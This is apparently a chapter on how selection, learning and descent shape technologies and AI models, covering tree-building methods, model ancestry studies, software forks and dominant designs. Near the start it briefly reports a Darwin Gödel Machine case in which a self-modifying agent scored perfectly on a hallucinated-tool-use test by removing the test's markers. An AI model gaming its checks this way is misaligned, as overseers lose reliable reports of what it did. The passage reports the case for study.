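Inherited learning outpaces selection here in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. As the learners catch up, they also remove the differences that selection works on. An industry whose firms learn quickly from one another would likewise show little selection in a Price decomposition, even if any firm that fell behind would lose market share.

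These speeds apply only if the evaluator, which judges which variant is best, has the right target. If it doesn't, search moves the lineage quickly towards the wrong behaviour, and the population can recover only if the rare members that already behave correctly outgrow the rest. Suppose the right share for the action is 60 per cent and the evaluator's target is 50. By Lo and Zhao's formula for lost growth, the correct lineage has an advantage of about 2 per cent per generation and needs roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. If the target is 55, less growth is lost each generation, but the correct lineage's advantage is only half a per cent, so it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half.

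Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One test checked for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports using a tool that it never used. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on. The system had no equivalent of the rare correct lineage, so people had to notice the error.

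### What a Price decomposition of AI models would need

No one has to simulate a market to ask how much of the improvement in the AI that people use comes from selection. For two dates, the calculation needs:

- each model's score on the same test, taken under the same conditions
- each model's share of use
- the dates on which models appeared and retired, and why they retired
- the earlier model, if any, that each new one derives from or replaces.

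The scores are easy to obtain because a model's weights don't change. A researcher can give this year's test to a model from three years ago, but can't test a factory as it was three years ago. Testing a retired closed model would require the laboratory's cooperation. Parentage is partly recorded for open models, for example in the family trees on Hugging Face.

Use is much harder to measure. A download count shows how many times people copied a file, not how much work the model did afterwards. Laboratories know how much each of their closed models is used, and companies that resell access to many laboratories' models know how much their own customers use them.

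Researchers would also have to decide what the members of the population are. Suppose laboratory A has 60 per cent of all use with a model that scores 50, and laboratory B has 40 per cent with one that scores 60. A then replaces its model with one that scores 70 and moves all its users over. The average score, weighted by use, rises from 54 to 66. If the members are laboratories, all 12 points are learning within A. If they are models with no recorded parents, the 12 points are net entry, because the old model counts as an exit and the new one as an unrelated entrant. If the new model counts as the old one's offspring, the 12 points come from the difference between parent and child. None of the gain is selection by users, because A moved them itself, but researchers can know this only if the reason for the old model's retirement is on record.

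The result would depend on the unit used to measure use, as it depended on the choice between hours and output in steel. If a model learns to answer in half as many tokens, its share falls when use is counted in tokens but not when it is counted in requests. The token market also suggests that it would be unwise to record only the trait of interest. If users are moving to cheaper models that make more mistakes, average accuracy will fall even though nobody wants it to, and only data that include price will show why.

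## Reconstructing the ancestry of technologies and AI models

To separate the effects of selection and learning on an industry's progress, researchers need to know which older plant or model each new one descends from, and often nobody has recorded this. Biologists have the same problem with species, so they compare living organisms and work out which family tree best explains the similarities. Researchers have since applied these methods to baskets, musical instruments and AI models. Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that descent with modification does not require culture to come in gene-like units, so researchers can use the methods without first settling whether routines or ideas are replicators. But a family tree assumes that things inherit their traits from ancestors, whereas makers also borrow from competitors.

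### How to infer a family tree

Researchers code each artefact as a list of traits and look for new traits that only some artefacts share. A new trait found in only two artefacts suggests that both inherited it from an ancestor the others don't have. An old trait is poor evidence of a close relationship, because any artefact in the group may have kept it from a more distant ancestor. Researchers tell new traits from old ones by comparing the group with a close relative outside it.

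Suppose the outsider is a plain old kettle, and a researcher wants to know how three later kettles are related:

| Trait | Plain kettle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinged lid | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Whistle | no | yes | yes | no |
| Wooden handle | no | yes | no | no |
| Enamel coat | no | no | no | yes |

If A and B are the closest relatives, each trait had to appear only once, for a total of four changes. If C is closest to either of them, the whistle must have appeared twice, or appeared once and then vanished, for a total of five. The usual rule, parsimony, is to choose the tree with the fewest changes, which groups A with B. Only the whistle is useful for choosing between the trees, because all three later kettles have the lid, and the handle and the coat each occur in just one.

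Now suppose B's maker copied a curved spout from C. The true tree needs six changes, because the spout appears twice. The false tree that pairs B with C also needs six, including one for the spout and two for the whistle, so a single borrowed trait makes it look as good as the true one. If the researcher codes the spout as two traits, such as its curve and its filter, the false tree looks better because it needs seven changes and the true tree needs eight.

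The retention index measures how well a set of traits fits a tree:

RI = (G − S)/(G − M)

- S is the number of changes the tree needs.
- M is the number needed if every trait fitted perfectly, here one per trait.
- G is the number needed if all the artefacts were equally related, so that the tree had no groups.

An index of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the tree does no better than a tree with no groups. For the four original traits, G is 5 while S and M are both 4, so the index is 1. Adding the borrowed spout as a single trait gives (7 − 6)/(7 − 5) = 0.5 for both trees. Adding it as two traits gives 0.67 for the false tree and 0.33 for the true one. A high index therefore shows that the data are tree-like, but the tree may still be wrong.

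Twenty artefacts can be arranged in about 8 × 10²¹ possible trees, so computers search for a good one without checking them all. Newer methods calculate probabilities instead of counting changes. A Bayesian analysis estimates how readily traits appear and disappear, calculates how probable the observed traits are on different trees, and returns a range of trees with a probability for each. Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021) prefer this approach in *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* because a single best tree hides the uncertainty.

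### How tree-like culture is

Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether cultures mainly branch, as groups split and children learn from their parents, or mainly blend, as neighbours trade and copy one another. Collard, Shennan and Tehrani (2006), in *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities and differences*, tested this with 21 cultural data sets, including Californian baskets, Turkmen weaving and Neolithic pottery. They found the best tree for each data set and compared the trees' retention indices with those of 21 biological data sets. The average was 0.59 for culture and 0.61 for biology, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that blending has not always dominated, and that researchers should test which process did in each case.

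Their biological figures, however, average 0.69 for the 11 data sets on anatomy and behaviour but only 0.51 for the 10 on DNA. DNA has four letters, so unrelated lineages often arrive at the same letter by chance, which lowers the index without any borrowing. The index for culture falls between the two, and it may also be low for reasons other than borrowing. *African harps as units of cultural evolution* lists several, such as similar materials, a return to an older form and mistakes in coding. A middling index is therefore weak evidence about how much people borrowed.

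Most of the cultural data sets also describe the crafts and customs of small communities, where people often learn from their relatives. Manufacturers can buy a competitor's product and take it apart, so the ancestry of their products may be much less tree-like.

### Psalteries, cornets and cars

In 2007, Ilya Tëmkin and Niles Eldredge built a family tree of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked instrument similar to a zither, using features such as its ornaments and the shape of its sound-hole. According to Howe and Windram's *Phylomemetics* (2011), the tree put Slavic and Finnic psalteries closest together, with Latvian and Lithuanian ones further away. But the Slavic languages are most closely related to Latvian and Lithuanian. Tëmkin and Eldredge inferred that instrument makers had learned from their geographical neighbours rather than from those who spoke related languages. Some traits did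 not fit the tree, which suggested either borrowing or independent invention.

The ancestry of the cornet, a brass instrument similar to a trumpet, was much harder to reconstruct. Eldredge, a palaeontologist who collects cornets, had earlier drawn a tree of 36 of them from 17 traits. According to the blog post *Cornets* (2013), it looked more like a bush, because new features soon appeared in many lineages. Some also spread to older designs. For example, a figure in Eldredge's *Paleontology and Cornets* shows that makers retrofitted the English bell, the flared end of the instrument, to cornets with Stölzel valves, an early type. A feature can therefore be newer than the design it appears on, which can cause errors in any method that assumes shared new features were inherited.

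Tëmkin and Eldredge could not get a clear tree of cornets from the traits alone and had to add historical information. Their final diagram of 39 cornets was a network. They started from a tree, used another program to propose links between its branches, and dropped links that no trait supported in any of the most parsimonious trees. *Cornets* expresses doubt that anyone else could repeat this procedure. Because the network is partly based on historical records, its agreement with those records is not an independent test.

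The same problem occurs with football, whose history is known. Evans and colleagues describe a tree of football codes that placed Canadian football close to the American varieties. Canadian football descends from Rugby Union, but borrowing between neighbours had hidden this ancestry.

In a 2015 study, Sergi Valverde and Ricard Solé used networks of historical connections between programming languages to account for borrowing among them. They recovered the main families of languages but also found that designers widely exchanged features between them. New languages tended to appear in bursts and often combined parts of earlier ones.

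In a 2016 study, Erik Gjesfjeld and colleagues analysed American cars and trucks made between 1896 and 2014 without reconstructing their ancestry. They took the dates at which each model is known to have existed and, using a method that palaeontologists apply to fossils, estimated how often new models appeared and old ones disappeared. Both rates fell about fourfold, and over the last thirty years of the period more models disappeared than appeared. Competition explained the changes better than oil prices or economic growth did. This approach can't establish which car descended from which, but it avoids distortion from borrowed features.

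### How much borrowing a tree can survive

Simulations can test whether frequent borrowing makes trees useless for studying culture, as critics argue, because the true tree is known. Evans and colleagues describe a study in which Simon Greenhill and others generated traits along the branches of two trees, let up to half the traits pass between branches every thousand years, and then tried to recover the trees from the traits. Bayesian methods still produced trees very similar to the originals when about 15 per cent of traits were borrowed every thousand years. The methods did worse when the tree was lopsided with short branches, or when most of the borrowing took place among a few branches.

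These results are less reassuring for products than for languages. A borrowing rate per thousand years is hard to apply to designs that are revised every year, so the more useful measure is how much makers borrow between one branching and the next. If each new model in a product line replaces 15 per cent of its features, chosen at random, with features from competitors, only about 20 per cent (0.85¹⁰) of the original features would remain after ten models. Borrowing in an industry may also be concentrated, if everyone copies a few leading firms.

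Researchers also disagree about using a finished tree to study how other traits evolved. Charles Nunn and colleagues concluded from simulations that this is safe only when people almost certainly inherited those traits rather than borrowing them. Thomas Currie and colleagues replied that the simulated borrowing was unrealistically frequent, and that the tree-based methods did no worse than ordinary regression, which ignores ancestry.

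Inferred trees can also be checked against real histories. Howe and Windram describe experiments in which volunteers copied a text by hand in an order fixed by the organisers. Researchers who did not know the order then inferred it from the copying errors, and their trees generally agreed with the true history. Medieval scribes, however, sometimes worked from two manuscripts at once. Scholars can detect this by drawing a separate tree for each part of the text and looking for a copy whose position changes between trees. They can also use network methods, which let branches rejoin when traits support conflicting groups. *The transmission of pottery technology among prehistoric European hunter-gatherers* applied network methods to pottery and found strong signs of blending.

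Another option is to choose traits that people seldom borrow. Linguists use basic vocabulary, such as the words for "bird" and "hand". A tree of 400 Austronesian languages built from such words may have misplaced only 25 of them. It also fits archaeological and genetic evidence that the family began spreading from Taiwan about 5,000 years ago. No one has an equivalent list for manufactured goods, and parts of the same object, such as a cornet's bell and valves, can have different histories. *Testing for Divergent Transmission Histories among Cultural Characters* (Matthews, Tehrani and colleagues, 2011) uses Iranian textiles to show how a Bayesian analysis can identify such differences.

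### Family trees from what models write

AI models allow a better test, because the parentage of many open models is on record. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compared language models by treating prompts as genes and the beginnings of the models' answers as alleles, the variants of a gene. The method has four steps:

1. Take 128 unfinished lines from a collection of mathematical texts or computer programs.
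2. Have each model continue every line 32 times, and keep the first four characters of each continuation.
3. Calculate the distance between every two models from how often their continuations begin in the same way.
4. Build a tree by neighbour-joining. This algorithm joins the two models that are closest after allowing for their distances from all the others, treats them as one, and repeats.

The lines must leave some room for choice. If every model continued a famous quotation in the same way, the prompt would reveal nothing about kinship. The distance comes from a formula that the geneticist Masatoshi Nei devised for populations:

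S = Σpq/√(Σp² × Σq²), and D = −log S

- p and q are the shares of the first and second model's continuations that begin in a particular way.
- Σ means adding up over all beginnings and all prompts.
- S is the similarity, from 0 to 1, and D is the distance.

Suppose there is one prompt and two possible beginnings. The first model uses them 75 and 25 per cent of the time, and the second uses each half the time. Then S is 0.5/√(0.625 × 0.5), or about 0.89, and D is about 0.11.

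Yax and colleagues tested the method on five models descended from Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. With the mathematical prompts, it recovered their documented tree perfectly. With the programming prompts, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. When they applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped them into their known families.

Some features of AI models make these larger trees hard to interpret. The common ancestor of two species is usually extinct, but an ancestral model such as Mistral 7B can still be available. If researchers include it, neighbour-joining places it at the tip of a branch, as if it were a cousin of its descendants. Chat services also add hidden text to each prompt, so the models no longer receive identical prompts, or "genes". Models can also resemble each other without a shared ancestor. OPT, Pythia and one of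 the Falcon models appeared close together, probably because their developers had trained them on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared whole answers instead of only the first four characters. They gave each of 305 models 600 questions and texts from six standard tests. Another model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so "holiday" and "vacation" would get similar lists. They joined each model's lists end to end and compressed the result into the model's "DNA" by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between models. Neighbour-joining then builds a tree from those distances.

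The test of the method used 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs. A classifier trained on four fifths of the pairs sorted the rest correctly about 92 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when it used PhyloLM's distances. But it was tested on only about 33 pairs, and random pairs are easy to rule out because most come from different families. Telling a parent from a sibling would be a harder test, and the classifier does not identify which model in a pair came first.

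Branch lengths are also hard to interpret. *LLM DNA* infers from them that the Qwen and Gemma families evolved faster than Llama, Meta's family of open models. But fine-tuning a Llama model on just 10 examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by only 0.80, so a long branch doesn't necessarily mean a lot of development.

A September 2026 comparison by Tieman and Markou, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, raises further doubts about PhyloLM. They measured how well two models' answers compress together. If the answers take up 400 and 500 bytes separately but 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. The distance is smaller when the answers have more in common. They then removed the part of the distance that the answers' length and mix of characters would predict.

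Tieman and Markou compared the compression measure with PhyloLM on 30 models. The two rankings of model pairs had a correlation of only 0.10, or 0.30 after allowing for each model's general style. When they replaced PhyloLM's prompts with their own, the new PhyloLM distances had a correlation of only 0.60 with the original ones. Only the compression measure helped to predict which models would make the same mistakes. This doesn't show that PhyloLM gets ancestry wrong, because models can make the same mistakes without sharing an ancestor. Tieman and Markou also had to use chat services, where the first four characters of a reply are often just a polite opening. But a tree that depends this much on the choice of prompts is weak evidence of ancestry for chat models.

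### Family trees from weights

For open models, researchers can compare the weights directly. Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, propose two ways to identify which models are related and which is the parent. The simpler one groups models with similar weights and picks the model with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) in each group as the parent. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.4 have a norm of 0.5, and if fine-tuning changes the second weight to 0.5, the norm rises to 0.58. Yu and Wang show mathematically that training should usually increase the norm, at least in a simplified setting.

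Their second method trains a detector on models whose parentage is known. It takes the weights of two models side by side and estimates the probability that one came from the other. It then assigns each model its most probable parent, or none. They tested both methods on 366 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and 95 Llama models. The table gives the percentage of parent-child pairs in which each method identified the parent correctly:

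| Family | Norm alone | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96 | 99 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 97 | 98 |
| Llama 2 | 89 | 92 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 80 |

The detector identified every related pair, so its mistakes were about which model came first. For Llama 3, using the norm alone was little more accurate than chance.

The detector's accuracy also fell over generations. Yu and Wang fine-tuned a set of image-recognition models three times in succession. The detector matched 88 per cent of the children and grandchildren to the original models, but only 74 per cent of the great-grandchildren. It allows each model only one parent, so it can't represent a model made by merging others.

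### Training on another model's output

Developers often train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. The new model may take its weights from one source and much of its behaviour from another. This is horizontal transfer, as when a firm copies the spout of a competitor's kettle.

Comparing weights should still identify the model that supplied the weights, unless further training has changed them too much. It can't identify the model that wrote the answers, because the developer copied none of that model's weights. If the developer trained the new model from scratch, comparing weights has no parent to find. Methods that compare answers could place the new model near either source. *LLM DNA* counts both distillation and fine-tuning as descent, so a student's closeness to its teacher would not be an error under its definition.

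In one known case, however, inherited weights seem to have influenced the comparison more than the teacher did. DeepSeek made several small models by training Qwen models on answers from its own R1, and in the map of 305 models in *LLM DNA*, they appear near other Qwen models. One case is too few to generalise from. The experiment with 10,000 examples doesn't settle the question either, because the solutions came from a larger Llama model in the same family as the student. A better test would fine-tune one model on more and more answers from an unrelated one, and record when the inferred tree moves it to the teacher's family.

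Researchers could also use the scholars' method for scribes who worked from two manuscripts. If a model's weights resemble one possible parent's and its answers resemble another's, it may have learned from the second. Release dates would help, since a model can't learn from one that did not yet exist. But two models also give similar answers if their developers trained them on the same web pages, so researchers would still need to know something about the training data.

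## Forks in open-source software and in open AI models

Researchers have less to infer about ancestry in open-source software, because developers usually record which project they copied. An open-source licence lets anyone copy a program's source code, change it and publish the result. A fork is a new project that starts from an exact copy of the original's code, so heredity is perfect at the start, and then develops separately. Researchers can count how many forks and originals survive.

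GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has an incomplete record of forks. For example, it does not list several complete copies of Linux as forks. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) explains that Linux developers make their copies with a typed command instead of GitHub's fork function, so the site doesn't record the copies' link to the original.

### How a fork begins

GitHub also uses the word "fork" for a public copy of someone else's project that a developer makes to change the code, for example to fix a bug. The developer then sends the owners a pull request, which asks them to accept the change. Researchers call these copies social forks. They are much more common than lasting splits, which researchers call hard forks.

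Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, searched for lasting splits among the 47 million copies on GitHub in June 2019. They used a program to find copies with signs of independence, such as a new name, a hundred changes of their own, a year of activity or pull requests from outsiders. They then discarded copies whose developers had sent 30 per cent or more of their changes back to the original. That left 15,306 forks, about one copy in 3,000. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes.

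They also interviewed 18 developers, mostly owners of forks. More than half had made their copy to contribute to the original, and developed it separately when the original's owners didn't reply or turned them down. One heard back after two months, by which time other people were already interested in his copy. Earlier work by the same group, summarised in *Same File, Different Changes* (2021), found that projects that accept fewer pull requests are more likely to have hard forks. In many cases, then, the lineage splits when changes stop going back to the original, which can be long after the copy was made.

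Forking used to be more deliberate. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, its own website and mailing lists, and a separate group of developers. Programmers regarded this as a last resort because it divided the community and duplicated work. By 2020 the stigma had mostly gone, and only about 36 per cent of the forks on GitHub had changed their name.

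### How many forks survive

Robles and González-Barahona found 220 significant forks by going through about 1,500 Wikipedia pages in 2011. The most common reason for forking was technical (27 per cent), usually that the original project's developers had refused a new feature. In 20 per cent of cases, development of the original project had stopped or seemed likely to stop. Other forks began because developers wanted more say in the project (13 per cent), had legal reasons such as a dispute over the licence (11 per cent), or worked for a company with commercial plans for the code (9 per cent).

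One lineage can split for several of these reasons. The office suite OpenOffice.org began as a commercial fork of StarOffice. After the software company Oracle took over Sun, which owned OpenOffice.org, developers who distrusted Oracle's intentions split off LibreOffice. Developers may also have a deeper disagreement than the one they state. The messaging program Pidgin was forked ostensibly because its main developers wouldn't let users resize a text box, but that was not the whole disagreement.

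The table shows what had become of the projects by the time of the survey. The second column leaves out the 44 forks that developers started to rescue a failing project:

| Outcome | All forks | Without rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects active | 95 | 95 |
| Only the fork active | 65 | 21 |
| Only the original active | 30 | 30 |
| Neither active | 19 | 19 |
| Fork rejoined the original | 7 | 7 |
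| Other | 2 | 2 |

The software writer David Wheeler expected most forks to fail because maintaining a fork is harder than announcing one. Excluding the rescues, forks failed slightly more often than originals, but in over half the cases both the fork and the original survived.

These figures probably overstate how well forks do, because a fork that failed within a month is unlikely to appear on Wikipedia. All 44 rescue forks were still active, but on GitHub, Zhou and colleagues found 1,052 forks of projects that had already stopped, and only 632 of them stayed active for more than half a year.

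They also found 14,254 forks of projects that were active at the time of the split. Both projects remained active in only 5 per cent of these cases. The fork outlived the original in 51 per cent and did not in 44 per cent. Famous projects, like those on Wikipedia, may attract enough developers to sustain two versions, but most projects on GitHub don't.

The 51 per cent is not evidence that forks usually outcompete their originals. The program used a year of activity as one sign of a fork, so it was more likely to miss short-lived ones. Many of the originals might also have stopped without any competition.

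### Two splits over licences

The XFree86 software drew windows on the screens of many Linux computers. In 2004 its owners adopted a licence incompatible with the GPL, which covers much other free software, and developers responded by starting a fork called X.Org. The companies and programmers who relied on XFree86 backed the fork. The original core team soon disbanded, and development of XFree86 stopped.

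The database Redis went through a similar split twenty years later, but both versions have survived. Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that websites can retrieve it quickly. For 15 years its BSD licence had let anyone use the code, even in products they sold. On 20 March 2024 the company Redis replaced this with terms that prevented cloud providers from selling Redis as a service without the company's agreement. The older code remained free to copy. According to *Forking Ahead* (Lorusso, 2025), contributors from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Ericsson, Oracle and Google used it to start a fork called Valkey.

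Dawn Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, describes the usual course of such splits. Investors want more profit from a project whose code other companies also sell, so its owner restricts the licence. The owner can do this only if it controls the project and has the necessary rights to the contributors' code. Outsiders then fork the last open version if they have enough people to maintain it, which is rare. About 18 projects had abandoned open-source licences since 2018, and Foster found only five lasting forks among recent cases. She also cites an analysis that found no sign that the new licences improved the owners' financial results.

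Redis kept most of its developers. Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, counted 24 people who had contributed code in the four months before the split. In the following year, nine stopped contributing, two did less and 13 did more. Redis employees contributed more, and the project's founder, Salvatore Sanfilippo, returned. In May 2025 Redis again offered an open-source licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to share the changes.

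Valkey grew from 18 contributors to 49 in 18 months. Visser, writing for Percona, which sells support for Valkey, reports that Valkey's developers opened 865 pull requests in 2025 and Redis's opened 537, a lead of about 60 per cent. He also gives monthly figures of 80 for Valkey and 42 for Redis, almost a twofold difference, but the Redis figure also covers 2024. The analyst firm RedMonk, whose customers include Amazon, Google and Percona, reports in *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) that Valkey's developers had recorded slightly more changes than Redis's in all but two months, and that Valkey's lead in active contributors was usually in single digits.

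Figures for the use of Valkey and Redis are harder to reconcile. AWS's *Valkey turns two* says that tens of thousands of AWS customers have moved hundreds of thousands of database clusters to Valkey. But in a survey of developers who use Django, a toolkit for building websites, 53 per cent used Redis to store temporary data and 7 per cent used Valkey. The Django Software Foundation ran the survey with the software company JetBrains from May to July 2026, and JetBrains published these results. Both sets of figures may be true, since AWS was describing its own customers and the survey covered only Django developers. Some developers may also still say "Redis" when their cloud provider runs Valkey.

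### What decides which side survives

Redis and Valkey began with the same code but differed in their licences and in who controlled them, so better code can't explain why developers moved to Valkey in the first weeks. If this was selection, it acted at first on the terms of use, and only later on how well each version worked.

Support from employers also mattered. By RedMonk's count, Amazon had 30 contributors to Valkey, and Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google each had at least three. Foster compared three forks that followed licence changes and found that they drew contributors from more organisations than the originals did, especially under a neutral foundation such as the Linux Foundation, which hosts Valkey. A project with many backers is less likely to collapse when one of them withdraws. But Redis has continued mainly with its own employees, so a single committed company can be enough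 to sustain a project.

Users also have to be able to switch. Techzine reports that Valkey kept the commands of Redis 7.2, the last version under the old licence, so programs that use only those commands can run on Valkey unchanged. This makes it easy to switch to the fork, but switching in either direction will become harder as the two projects add different features.

### Code that crosses between forks

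After a split, each project can still take improvements from the other if the licences allow it. Redis may use Valkey's BSD-licensed code, but Valkey can't use Redis's newer code without accepting the AGPL's conditions, so horizontal transfer works in only one direction. The two projects have also built some similar features independently, such as one for slot statistics, which Redis had at first rejected. Someone reconstructing their history from features alone might wrongly conclude that one project had borrowed these from the other.

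Unclear authorship can also prevent a fork's changes from being merged back into the original. Linux developers once maintained their own fork of the GNU project's C library, a collection of basic functions that most programs need. They went back to GNU's version after it improved, but some of their changes could not be added to it because nobody was sure who had written the code, and GNU is strict about recording copyright.

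Only about one in six of the forks that Zhou and colleagues studied had ever taken code from the original project or given any back, though their method misses some transfers. Several owners said they wanted to exchange code but found it too much work once the projects had diverged. The developers of Marlin, a program that controls 3D printers, fixed one fault two years after it had been fixed in its fork Ultimaker.

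*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much forks of popular projects contribute back to the originals, using 3,820 forks that each had at least 100 changes of their own and some activity in the previous year. The median fork had offered only about 7 per cent of its changes to the original. Yet the original projects' maintainers accepted 90 per cent of the pull requests they received, and bug and security fixes made up 42 per cent of a sample of 30,000. Only 17 per cent of 5,000 rejections involved technical concerns. More often, someone had already made the same change, or the contributor had broken the project's submission rules.

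Developers presumably offer the changes they expect the original project's owners to want, and many of the rest suit only the fork. The high acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that the owners would have accepted the other 93 per cent. But some useful changes don't reach other projects that could use them. Zhu and colleagues examined 153 cases in which a security fix seemed to be missing from a related project, and in 83 of them the project was potentially still vulnerable.

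An abandoned fork can harm people who still depend on it. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in a family of programs for unpacking archive files. The most widely used of these, tokio-tar, was an unmaintained fork, so it would not get a fix. Its users had to switch to another fork, and many had not known that maintenance had stopped.

### Why sibling models resemble each other

The recorded family tree of open AI models is much larger than that of software forks. Laufer and colleagues found some lineages nearly 40 generations deep. The descriptive labels of models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent's labels.

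A small calculation shows why this points to directed change. Suppose a parent has 100 traits, each either present or absent, and every child changes ten at random. Each child then differs from the parent in ten traits, and two siblings differ from each other in about 18, because they have usually changed different ones. If every child instead makes the same eight changes and two random ones of its own, each still differs from the parent in ten traits, but two siblings differ in only about four.

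The licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and these changes tended to go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84 per cent of the changes followed that order. Only about half should have done so if the changes had no direction. The changes were mostly from restrictive or commercial licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, or towards licences that require sharing.

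Valkey also has a more permissive licence than Redis, but its founders had the right to keep the terms of the code they copied. Someone who labels a Gemma derivative "MIT" may have no right to do so, because Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's agreement, and the new label doesn't cancel that requirement. The pattern is therefore good evidence of what developers want or assume, but not of what the law allows.

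Siblings may also resemble each other partly because of the tools developers use. If a popular fine-tuning program adds the same label to every model it produces, siblings will share a label their parent lacks. About 30 per cent of derivative models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The labels could therefore change in a common direction even if the weights did not. Comparing the weights of siblings made with different tools could test this.

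### How models acquired vision

A trait that requires real changes to a model should be less sensitive to labelling habits. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same records to study vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Of 22,928 models that developers had fine-tuned from text models, only 50 (about one in 460) carried a vision-language label. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned vision-language models, 1,005 (94.5 per cent) had a vision-language parent.

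Vision-language models had 1,526 fine-tuned children on record, of which 1,005, or 66 per cent, kept the vision-language label. Fine-tuning seldom introduces vision into a lineage, but the label disappears in about a third of these children. Some of those may still accept images under a different label.

Even the count of 50 apparent conversions may be too high. Cebrian also found 14 vision-language models among 10,487 quantized copies of text models. Quantization can't add vision to a model, so someone probably mislabelled the parent or the copy in these 14 cases. The same error rate among fine-tuned models would account for about 30 of the 50.

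Cebrian compares the spread of vision among AI models to a founder effect, in which a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it. Donut, a document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver, was the parent in 28 per cent of the recorded cases where one vision-language model was fine-tuned from another. The top three parents accounted for almost half of these cases. Conversions of text models to vision-language models came in a brief burst in late 2024.

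But about 60 per cent of the vision-language models had no recorded parent, and many of these may not be new lineages. Developers often build such a model by connecting an existing text model to a component that processes images. For example, the second most prolific parent is a version of LLaVA whose name includes the text model Mistral 7B. Arthur described this kind of invention, in which people combine technologies that already work. Text models may therefore have contributed far more to vision-language models than the 50 conversions suggest.

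Both studies of models use records from July 2025, so the proportions may have changed since. If more developers now train base models on images from the start, fewer model families will need vision added later.

### Upkeep, extinction and return flow

Copying is almost free for both software and AI models, but a software fork needs continual work afterwards. Its developers have to fix faults and keep up with changes in the systems it runs on, so forks compete for developers' time. A fine-tuned model keeps working as it did at release without such upkeep. This may help to explain why the projects in Zhu and colleagues' study averaged only four active forks each, while a popular AI model can have hundreds of recorded children.

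Extinction also means different things for software and models. A software project dies when its developers leave, though others can revive it, as with the rescue forks. A model is more likely to fall out of use because a better base model has appeared. Its file may stay on Hugging Face for years, so its presence there doesn't show that anyone still uses it. The surveys of software forks counted survivors, whereas Laufer and colleagues and Cebrian counted offspring but didn't measure how long models remained in use. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly with survival rates for software.

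Open-source software and open AI models differ most in what the original's developers can take back from a fork. A software developer can often copy a few lines that fix a fault and leave the rest of the program alone. Fine-tuning may adjust millions of weights slightly, and usually nobody can identify which ones produced a particular improvement. The base model's owner can learn from a derivative's data or methods when training the next version, or merge the two models' weights, but both produce a new model.

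Corrections to the original have the same difficulty reaching its forks. Zhu and colleagues followed 33,767 software changes that did reach other forks, and the median time from a change's creation to its adoption by the last fork to adopt it was about three days. If a developer corrects a dangerous behaviour in a base model, existing derivatives keep the old weights. Their makers would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model or train the correction into each derivative separately.

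## Breakthroughs and dominant designs

Unlike forks, which start as identical copies and diverge, the products of a new industry often start out very different and converge. Of the roughly 4,200 cars made in the United States in 1900, more than three quarters ran on steam or electricity. By the 1920s almost every manufacturer was making petrol cars with the engine at the front. A configuration that most producers adopt after a period of rival designs is called a dominant design. Researchers disagree about whether dominant designs drive weaker firms out of an industry and whether the best design usually becomes dominant.

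### The technology cycle

The management scholars Anderson and Tushman proposed in 1990 that technologies go through a repeating cycle:

1. A discontinuity, or breakthrough, greatly improves on what was possible before.
2. In an era of ferment, firms try rival versions of the new technology, which also competes with the old one.
3. A dominant design emerges.
4. In an era of incremental change, firms make small improvements to that design until the next discontinuity.

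They counted a design as dominant if a single configuration, or a narrow range of similar ones, took more than half of new sales and kept that share for at least four years. For production equipment, they used new installations instead of sales. Suppose a design takes 30, 45, 55, 60, 58 and 62 per cent of sales over six years. It becomes dominant in the third year, but nobody can know this until the end of the sixth.

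Anderson and Tushman tested the cycle on cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982). They chose a main measure of performance for each, such as the daily output of a cement kiln or the speed of a minicomputer's processor, and looked for large jumps in the best performance available. One jump came from the rotary kiln, which burned cement continuously in a turning cylinder.

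Where patents were not important, a single standard generally followed each breakthrough. The breakthrough itself never became the dominant design, which always performed below the best available at the time. Sales peaked only after a dominant design emerged. Most technical progress came in the eras of ferment.

The method may partly account for the result about progress. According to *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, a summary of the study, the hypothesis was that most improvement would occur outside the eras of incremental change. If improvement outside those eras includes the breakthroughs, which Anderson and Tushman chose because they were the largest jumps, the comparison is biased against incremental change. A single measure of performance also misses many small improvements, such as those in reliability. The late peak in sales is weak evidence that a standard makes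 a market grow, because sales of a successful new product usually rise for years anyway.

### Breakthroughs and existing skills

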